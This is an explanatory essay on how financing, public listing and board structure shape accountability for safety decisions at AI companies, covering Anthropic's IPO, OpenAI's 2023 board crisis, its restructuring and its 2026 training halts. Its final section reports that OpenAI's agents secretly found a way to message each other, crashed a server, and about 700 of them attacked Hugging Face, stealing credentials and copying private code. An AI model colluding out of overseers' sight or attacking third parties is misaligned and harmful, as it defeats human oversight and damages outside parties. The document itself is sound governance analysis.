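# Capital structure, public listing and accountability for safety decisions at AI companies

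## Accountability, ownership and control

Corporate governance is the rules and habits that determine who directs a company and whom they answer to. For the developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, it affects public safety as well as money. These companies raise enormous sums from outsiders to pay for chips, data centres and staff, and outsiders who supply that much money may gain influence over what happens to a model. A safety decision is a decision to delay, restrict, stop or resume the training or release of a model because of the harm it might do. The people who make such a decision are accountable for it when they must explain it to somebody who can obtain the facts, judge them and impose a consequence.

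In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Other safety decisions will be less clear. Suppose a model is ready but some of its test results are worrying, customers expect it this month, and a rival is about to release its own. Who can stop the release, and who can hold the decision-maker accountable for going ahead?

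*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and removes the commercial company's directors, can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Stokel-Walker found no equally clear account of who makes such decisions in the document that Anthropic published for its investors. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, according to sources cited in Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models after Amazon raised concerns about a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Amazon went to the government even though it is a shareholder in Anthropic and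 one of its main suppliers of computing.

### Freedom, duty and accountability

People arguing about these companies often confuse three things. Managers are free to slow down if they can postpone a release without losing their jobs or the company's funding. They have a duty to slow down if a law, charter, contract or regulator's order requires them to postpone a release under certain conditions. They are accountable for not slowing down if they must later justify going ahead to somebody with the power to act.

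Suppose a company's shareholders can replace the board, and through it the chief executive. Tests suggest that the company's new model would give hackers real help. The chief executive wants to delay its release by three months, but the shareholders want the revenue this quarter and tell her that her job depends on it. If she gives in and hackers use the model to cripple a chain of hospitals, the same shareholders, facing lawsuits and lost customers, can have her dismissed. If she held 51% of the votes, she could delay the release for three months or a year. She could also release the model immediately, and the other shareholders could not vote her out whatever happened to the hospitals. Majority control would therefore give her more freedom and make her less accountable, but she would have no duty to wait under either arrangement.

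The shareholders in this example were already an imperfect check. They punished a loss to themselves, and they might have ignored the harm if it had fallen only on strangers who could not sue.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, judge accountability to investors narrowly, by whether investors can replace the person who decides. By that test, they describe self-appointed guardians of a company's mission as "agents without principals". Courts, regulators and a nonprofit parent can also impose consequences, so a manager whom investors cannot replace may still be accountable to others. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, distinguishes a "greedy shareholder" problem, in which owners punish a prudent director for caution, from a "greedy director" problem, in which the director ignores the danger to the public. Insulating the board helps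 with the first problem but not the second, and it makes a greedy director harder to remove.

### Shares, directors and the sale of stock

A company's capital structure is the mix of shares, convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), debt and long-term commitments that finances it, with the rights attached to each. An ordinary share carries both control rights, which are the power to elect or remove directors and approve major changes to the company, and cash-flow rights, which are a claim to a share of its profits and value. Companies with dual-class shares issue two or more classes with different voting rights, usually so that founders can keep control while owning a minority of the equity.

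Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, separated voting rights from rights to profits almost completely. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim to profits. The seven co-founders hold this share through an entity called the Founder LLC. Another class of shares carries a claim to profits but, with narrow exceptions, no votes. A third class lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a "controlled company", meaning a listed company in which one holder or group can elect most of the directors. This status exempts it from some exchange rules on independent committees.

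Shareholders' cash-flow rights affect which decisions they favor. Weiss gives the example of a shareholder with a $50 million stake and a proposal that is equally likely to reduce it to $45 million or raise it to $60 million. The expected value is $52.5 million, so the shareholder has reason to support the proposal. If a rule caps the payout at $50 million, the shareholder gains nothing from the good outcome, the expected value drops to $47.5 million, and the shareholder has reason to object. Weiss applies this to stricter safety standards, which may cost money now but add value later. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits, apparently hoping to make them care less about money and more about the public, but a cap set at the wrong level could have made them more resistant to spending on safety.

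Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of care and loyalty. In Delaware, the US state where startups usually incorporate, this duty is commonly read as being for the benefit of shareholders. Shareholders who think directors have broken it can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit in the company's name against its own directors or officers. These suits are hard to win because, under the business judgment rule, courts defer to informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless they acted in bad faith or completely irrationally. Directors may also spend on safety if they believe unsafe AI is bad for business in the long run. Weiss concludes that boards of ordinary corporations already have most of the freedom that reformers want to give them.

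Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public benefit. According to *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, a PBC must report to its shareholders on the benefit at least every two years, but nobody outside has to review the report, and shareholders can drop the status by simple majority. Shareholders who hold enough shares may sue to enforce the balance, but Weiss notes that no such suit has come to light in Delaware. The directors' duty to weigh the public interest is therefore much weaker than a duty to stop a release.

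Before listing, a company raises money in private rounds, which are negotiated sales of shares to a small number of investors. The lead investor in a large round usually obtains a board seat, and investors often hold vetoes over strategic decisions, so control tends to pass from founders to investors over successive rounds. In an initial public offering (IPO), the company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and the shares then trade on an exchange. It must first file a prospectus, known as Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), setting out its finances, control and risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft for SEC review, then filed publicly on 26 October 2026. The SEC reviews what the company discloses to investors and does not approve the shares or the company's AI models.

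### Five channels from finance to a release

A company's financing can influence its safety decisions through votes, the need to raise the next funding round, fixed payments, employees' shares, and disclosure, which carries legal liability. Each can push the company towards release or towards caution.

Shareholder votes affect release decisions only indirectly. Under Delaware law the board runs the business, so by default even a controlling shareholder cannot order or forbid a release, only dismiss the directors. Impatient shareholders can use the threat of dismissal to speed up a model's release, and shareholders who fear a disaster can use it to delay one. Where founders hold a majority of the votes, neither group can dismiss the directors without the founders' support.

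A company's need for its next funding round gives power to investors who may have few votes. Venture capital investors, who buy stakes in young companies, pay in stages partly to gain this power, and one of them could demand the early release of an unsafe product as a condition of the next instalment. Weiss uses a small model to show that even a perfectly public-spirited controller might agree. In the model, a product has a net value to society of V, and a safety feature would add 10 but make the product somewhat less profitable. The investor threatens to withhold all further money, which would close the company, unless the product is released at once without the feature. Closure has a value of 0, so agreeing is better for society than closing if V is positive.

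| V without the feature | Controller's choice with no threat | Choice under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Release with the feature (5) | Closure (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

Without a threat from the investor, the controller secures the larger of V + 10 and 0. Under threat, the controller secures the larger of V and 0, and the loss is the difference between the two results. The loss is the full 10 whenever the product does more good than harm without the feature, because the controller would rather drop the feature than lose the product. All of this depends on the company being unable to replace the investor. With a year's cash in the bank, the controller builds the feature and ignores the threat. An investor could also make funding conditional on caution. Weiss notes that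 people known for their concern about existential risk led Anthropic's early funding rounds.

Purchase commitments, contracts that oblige a company to pay for computing capacity or other supplies in later years, push it towards releasing models because a pause delays new revenue but not the payments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. It also expects to pay SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. At that level, the SpaceXAI contract alone would take more than half of revenue. The pressure may be mild for a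 delay of a few weeks, since older models continue to earn money and staff can use the rented chips for testing. Lenders may even prefer caution, because they are owed a fixed amount and would lose money if the company failed but gain nothing extra if it did very well.

Startup employees commonly take part of their pay in shares, so a delay that lowers the company's value costs them personally. They can also threaten to leave together, as almost all of OpenAI's staff did after its board removed Altman in November 2023. He was back within days. Threats to leave can also favor caution. Weiss observes that a valued founder who threatens to quit over safety policy may endanger a company as much as an investor who threatens to stop funding it. A reputation for safety also helps with hiring. According to Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, most of Anthropic's quarrels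 with the White House improved its standing among the engineers it wanted to recruit.

Disclosure rules influence companies through the fear of liability for false statements. Rule 10b-5, a US securities regulation, forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also covers private sales, but a listing greatly increases the number of statements a company makes and the number of people who can sue over them. A company that has told the public it tests its models with care therefore has a legal reason to do so. Long warnings can weaken this incentive. Anthropic listed 93 pages of risks, including that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors who have read them will find it hard to complain later that the company hid the danger. Wang and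 Soni (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that the draft prospectus also left out how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Because this liability protects buyers of shares, people harmed by a model need another remedy.

### Does outside capital make a pause harder or easier?

One view is that outside capital makes a pause too expensive and that a public listing adds to the pressure. The best evidence is what Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni describe. It wrote that its revenue depends on new models, that a developer must release them continuously to stay among the leaders, and that safety work competes with computing power and salaries for limited funds. A company has little reason to exaggerate such constraints to people whose money it wants. In June, while one of Anthropic's most powerful models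 was off the market, Semafor described the approaching IPO as a further source of pressure on the company. Wang and Soni point out that Anthropic released a new model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. That is weaker evidence, because thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic means to slow down only if the whole industry does. Competition from rivals is the harder problem. Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission guardians to take whatever business a guarded company gives up, so a company that paused alone would cost its owners a great deal and might do little for the public.

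Those who see capital as a protection point to Anthropic's cash reserves. At the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by thezvi. In Weiss's model, a company in that position can refuse the investor. They also argue that a listing brings scrutiny. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), a law-journal article, argues that a prospectus exposes the economics of AI development in a way that no private funding round has. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's governance is hard to judge from outside because the company has to publish so little. Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems.

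Anthropic's cash looks smaller beside its cloud contracts, which total around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. The cash therefore secures its independence only while revenue keeps up. Scrutiny, meanwhile, needs somebody who can act on what it reveals. The L.A. Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders will have "zero voice". That is an overstatement, since ordinary shares carry 49.9% of the general votes by the count in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their holders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares or sue. A falling share price hurts a company that pays its staff in shares or needs to sell more of them, but matters much less otherwise.

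Some of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish managers' freedom from their accountability. A listing could reduce their freedom by making it harder to delay a release, and increase their accountability by making a reckless release harder to hide. People still disagree about whether a company that has raised its money must soon raise more, and whether those who learn of a bad decision can do anything about it. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is evidence against the strongest claim, that a company dependent on outside capital cannot pause. It is poor evidence about listed companies, because Altman had already signalled that OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting.

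## OpenAI in November 2023: a nonprofit board removes its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected donors to give, but they did not want investors to decide what happened to the technology. They therefore set up a company, controlled by the charity, whose investors could earn only a limited return and had no say in running it. In November 2023 the charity's directors used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later they agreed to take him back.

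### A charity in control of a company

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money but don't manage it. The charity owned the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, showed that the charity also controlled a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft owned 49%. The charity's board therefore governed every part of OpenAI, however small the charity's share of the profits.

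When OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership, it explained that investors and employees signed agreements putting the charity's mission ahead of their returns. The general partner could reinvest all the cash and never pay out a profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

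The partnership also capped each investor's earnings. In the first round, the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so an investor who put in $10 million could keep up to $1 billion. If that stake returned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the charity. TechCrunch used the same $10 million stake to explain why some people feared that OpenAI would turn out no different from other AI startups. Below the cap, every extra dollar went to the investor, who had as much reason to want it as any ordinary shareholder. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

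By late 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In return for $10 billion of that, it was to receive almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until repayment, up to an agreed cap, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2023). Microsoft had no seat on the board, and no investor could elect or remove a director or insist on a payout. The board could also decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That decision would have ended Microsoft's licences to the technology (TechRepublic, *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). Investors could not easily go to court over the mission either, because usually only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*,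 a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

Altman presented the arrangement as a safeguard against himself. In June 2023 he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

### Five days in November

The board then had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors and held no equity. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever later testified he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year. Znews' *Sự thật về cha đẻ ChatGPT*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation in Vietnamese, reports that he sent the independent directors self-deleting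 memos in the autumn of 2023. It adds that he had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, which he photographed with a phone to avoid detection on company devices.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he had been fired. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made the directors' work harder. The directors gave no example. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair of the board. He resigned from the company within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of the research director, Jakub Pachocki.

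Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning. Altman gathered his allies at his house in San Francisco the same day. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

The investors had no vote, but one of them, Josh Kushner's firm Thrive Capital, was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees. Kushner suspended the deal and said he would complete it only if Altman returned. Znews puts the deal at $86 billion. That must be the value it implied for the whole company, not the amount employees would receive, since Aprill and colleagues give a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion.

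Murati began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department and said it had jobs for all of OpenAI's employees too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, according to *因"缺乏信任"被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

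On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board. Znews reports that Altman helped choose both. Microsoft gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to board meetings.

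### The review and the directors' accounts

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

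The firm was external, but it worked for a board that Altman had helped to choose. According to Znews, the firm also produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions. Their conclusion about safety, however, is similar to what Toner had already said. After leaving the board, she wrote that the decision was about the directors' ability to supervise the company, and she denied that they had wanted to slow its work down.

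McCauley gave safety more weight. She testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. She said they also doubted whether the charity was meaningfully overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. After the review, she and Toner said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable (quoted in Techlife News, *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN*, 2024).

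Some of Altman's critics inside the company helped him return. Murati had taken complaints about his management to the board. In recorded testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said he had told different people opposite things. She said in June 2026 that she had campaigned for his return because OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it. Toner, however, testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that her own position would decide it.

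The directors believed that Altman was not giving them an honest picture of the company, and without one they could not have judged whether a model was safe to release. They were not trying to delay or withdraw a particular model. Their accounts are compatible if this lack of reliable information was their main worry.

### Why legal control was not enough

The directors legally controlled OpenAI, but the employees could resign, and the company ran on Microsoft's servers. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut it off, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Microsoft also held licences to OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there might have continued much of the same work.

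The employees also had money at stake. They had had few chances to sell their shares, and a planned sale to Thrive valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in 2023. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $3 million in the sale. After the dismissal, outside investors started pulling out of share purchases and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion.

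*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees, and suppliers like Microsoft, "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they stand to gain from the company's growth, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or their computers. On this view, OpenAI protected its mission from shareholders but gave large profit interests to people with far more power over it. Aprill and colleagues likewise suspect that the employees' letter would have meant more if the signers had not been hoping to profit.

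Money may not have been the main motive. Employees may have admired Altman, or distrusted a decision that nobody had explained to them, and their reasons can't be inferred from the signatures alone. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning. But Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign believable, and each new signature made it more so, because anyone who stayed would have held shares in a company with few staff left.

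Even directors who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in. Their choice was much like that of the controller in Weiss's model, who drops a safety feature because the investor will otherwise close the company. If they held out, most of the staff might continue the work at Microsoft, outside the charity's control. Taking Altman back would at least let the charity keep its legal powers over OpenAI, though these were now less effective because Altman and everyone else had seen what happened when the board used them. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker.

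### Tallarita's argument about amoral drift

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard scholar of corporate governance, argued in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that the episode exposed a general weakness. He borrowed the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for listed companies' tendency to abandon their social commitments under market pressure.

Suppose a chemical company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to stop treating its waste offers $110. A small shareholder would prefer the company to keep treating its waste, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she takes the extra $10. Thousands of others reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who expect such a bid may stop treating the waste themselves, to raise profits and keep the bidder away.

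As Matteo Gatti explains in a review for Jotwell, Tallarita argues that profit and safety can conflict, and that ordinary corporate governance will favor profit when the profits are large enough. A company serious about a social purpose must therefore restrain both its investors and its executives, as Board Agenda (2023) quotes him saying. According to Governance Intelligence, Fried and Reiter worry instead that protected directors will sacrifice a company's value to its mission. The dismissal gives their worry some support, since the directors put an enormous valuation at risk, but the reversal four days later supports Tallarita's argument.

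His next premise is that restraints on a company do not bind the people who leave it. Microsoft could hire Altman and his colleagues and so, in effect, buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders. The events of November 2023 are strong evidence for this, even though the mass move never took place, because the prospect of it was enough to reverse Altman's removal.

Tallarita then supposes that lawyers could write a perfect ban on putting profit first. He expects a company bound by such a ban to attract much less capital than rivals with vaguer commitments, because investors want profits. Anthropic may be one of the companies with vaguer commitments. Its trust elects most of the directors, but no ban of this kind binds the company, and its investors can still hope for large profits. The enormous sums it has raised would then be consistent with Tallarita's prediction.

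No contract can cover every eventuality, so corporate governance gives somebody the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. The last premise is that this right is useless if an AI system has escaped control and nobody can switch it off. The events at OpenAI could not test this premise. Even if it is true, a board could still act earlier by delaying a model before it becomes uncontrollable.

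Tallarita concludes that good corporate governance can help for a while, but governments must eventually impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. In the meantime, he wants companies to look for ways to make safety profitable and to appoint directors who see the risks differently from the developers. He thinks the board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts.

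The evidence for drift at OpenAI, meaning that the pursuit of profit displaced a social commitment, is incomplete because both WilmerHale and Toner denied that the directors had acted to slow the company down. Investors and employees with money at stake helped to reverse a decision about who should run OpenAI. This makes it plausible that they could also reverse a safety decision, but they did not do so in November 2023.

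### Bad preparation or bad structure?

A simpler explanation is that the directors prepared badly. WilmerHale found that they had rushed the decision and had not warned key stakeholders, held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize OpenAI. They chose an interim chief executive without making sure that she would support them, and they published none of the evidence that Sutskever had collected. A fuller account of their reasons might have persuaded some employees to wait before signing. If the directors had let the share sale close first, the employees who sold would already have been paid and would have had less reason to panic.

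Better preparation would have been risky too, because consulting Microsoft or questioning Altman's subordinates could have alerted him, and he needed only hours to organize his supporters. The board's structure may also have contributed to the directors' misjudgment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* speculates that the board could not sense how employees and Microsoft would react because it had no shareholders and little contact with the company's daily work.

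Poor preparation probably explains much of the speed and size of the revolt. Careful preparation might have prevented it, but employees would still have been free to resign and Microsoft free to hire them. Once the revolt had started, the structure gave the directors no way to keep the staff or the computers, so they could only try to persuade people to whom they had explained almost nothing.

A board might find it easier to defend holding back a dangerous model than dismissing a popular chief executive. It could cite test results, employees would keep their leader, and a short delay might do them little harm. The directors would still need managers to give them an accurate account of the tests.

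## OpenAI since 2024: private capital, a new structure and halted models

Less than a year after the charity's directors dismissed Altman and took him back, news emerged that OpenAI planned to free its business from the charity's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed the company to change the plan, and in 2025 it did so, leaving the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release. It also raised well over $100 billion from private investors that year.

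### The plan to end the charity's control

OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise money. Altman testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that a for-profit structure was the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* that the nonprofit form had made it difficult to raise capital and to pay employees in shares.

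These are good reasons for replacing capped profits with ordinary shares, but OpenAI had also proposed to end the charity's oversight of the business. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the proposals would have left the charity mainly making grants, with little meaningful control over the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired an independent financial adviser and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In 2025 OpenAI announced it would instead turn the business into a public benefit corporation under the charity's control, and on 28 October Jennings said she did not object.

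Five months later, OpenAI announced $122 billion in new capital, about nine times what Microsoft had invested by late 2023. OpenAI may have needed to remove the caps on profits to raise so much, but it did not need to end control by its charity, the Foundation, which still chose every director.

In the recapitalization, OpenAI exchanged the old stakes for new shares, and the Foundation received 26% of the company. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* (2025). The Foundation therefore has about a quarter of the cash-flow rights, but it has far more of the control rights. If a delay took $10 billion off the company's value, the Foundation, which has pledged $25 billion to health and AI safety, would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on grants.

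Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI is verified to have built AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI can now turn to other suppliers, so a threat by Microsoft to cut it off would be less serious than in November 2023. But the size of the new purchase commitment makes a long pause more expensive.

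### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) has 28 numbered clauses, and Delaware's conditions largely match them. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, and as long as it keeps them, its board has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the agreement does not describe that power as "sole", so it does not rule out other shareholders having a similar power. Even then, only the Foundation can choose the replacements.

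The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. An investor therefore cannot buy control of the board in a later funding round unless the Foundation agrees. The Foundation may give up its Class N shares, which would end its control.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation. If a new model would bring in $2 billion this quarter but did worryingly well in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count the $2 billion as a reason to release it. OpenAI's directors could not count it as a gain to shareholders,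 but they might argue that the revenue serves the mission because it pays for research at a company they consider safer than its rivals. Altman made much the same kind of argument in his testimony about the cost of safe AI. The clause forbids directors from basing a safety decision on shareholders' financial interests, but they can often find a permitted reason for the same decision.

The agreement also covers the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of the committee's leaders when OpenAI created it in May 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024). Under the 2025 terms, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend all company board meetings and receives the same information as the company's directors. The committee oversees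 safety in the development and deployment of models, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The agreement confirms that the committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

The agreement does not mention halting training. The committee could presumably demand a pause as a safety measure, since its remit includes development, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to do both. A model can do damage before its release, so it matters whether the committee can stop training.

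Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that such directors may be dazzled by the potential for profits. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to find one director besides Kolter who would serve only on its own board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

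Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run businesses that buy from OpenAI and appear as customers on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. As customers, they may want new models regardless of their views as directors.

### Who can enforce the promises

Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement applies only to the attorney general and the Foundation, so a shareholder, an employee or a victim of a cyberattack would have no claim under it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

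The attorneys general can hold OpenAI accountable in the full sense. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The attorney general can hire experts to review major transactions at the Foundation's expense and can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. But OpenAI has to give 21 days' notice only of events such as a change of control or a change to the company's mission, not of a model release, so the attorney general might first hear of a dangerous model from the news. OpenAI would also have kept its commitments if the committee considered only the mission but, through poor judgment, approved a model that later did great harm.

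Musk sued to change who controlled OpenAI. He wanted Altman removed from the board, and a victory for him could have derailed the planned stock market listing, according to PBS. A federal jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in 2026, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left Altman on the board and the Foundation in control.

### The committee and the chief executive

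The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, lets the chief executive or his designate decide whether to release a model. The committee can overrule a decision to release, but it cannot force the chief executive to release a model he wants to hold back. On paper, this favors caution, provided that the committee knows enough to object.

At the trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long. When the restructuring was completed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens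 that criticism, since the two formal delays are a modest example of the nonprofit doing so.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anybody to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the work is divided this way, the committee learns about a model mainly from the managers it is supposed to supervise, a problem the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had.

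By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect the new structure. The April 2025 version did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also set no detailed safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, its highest category of danger, although OpenAI had meant to add them before any model reached that level. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower document to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, which penalizes companies that break their own published rules. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, this document leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level. That commitment remained in the Preparedness Framework, which the coalition thinks OpenAI may take less seriously.

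### The halts of 2026

Many of the halts followed an attack by OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. Not For Private Gain gives the sequence of events. By May 2026, agents that were supposed to be working separately had found a way to exchange messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realize that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

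OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work, including reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack | Runs resumed one by one under new controls |
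| 7 August | Parts of the development and release of a new model, Astra | Signs that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Release in September |
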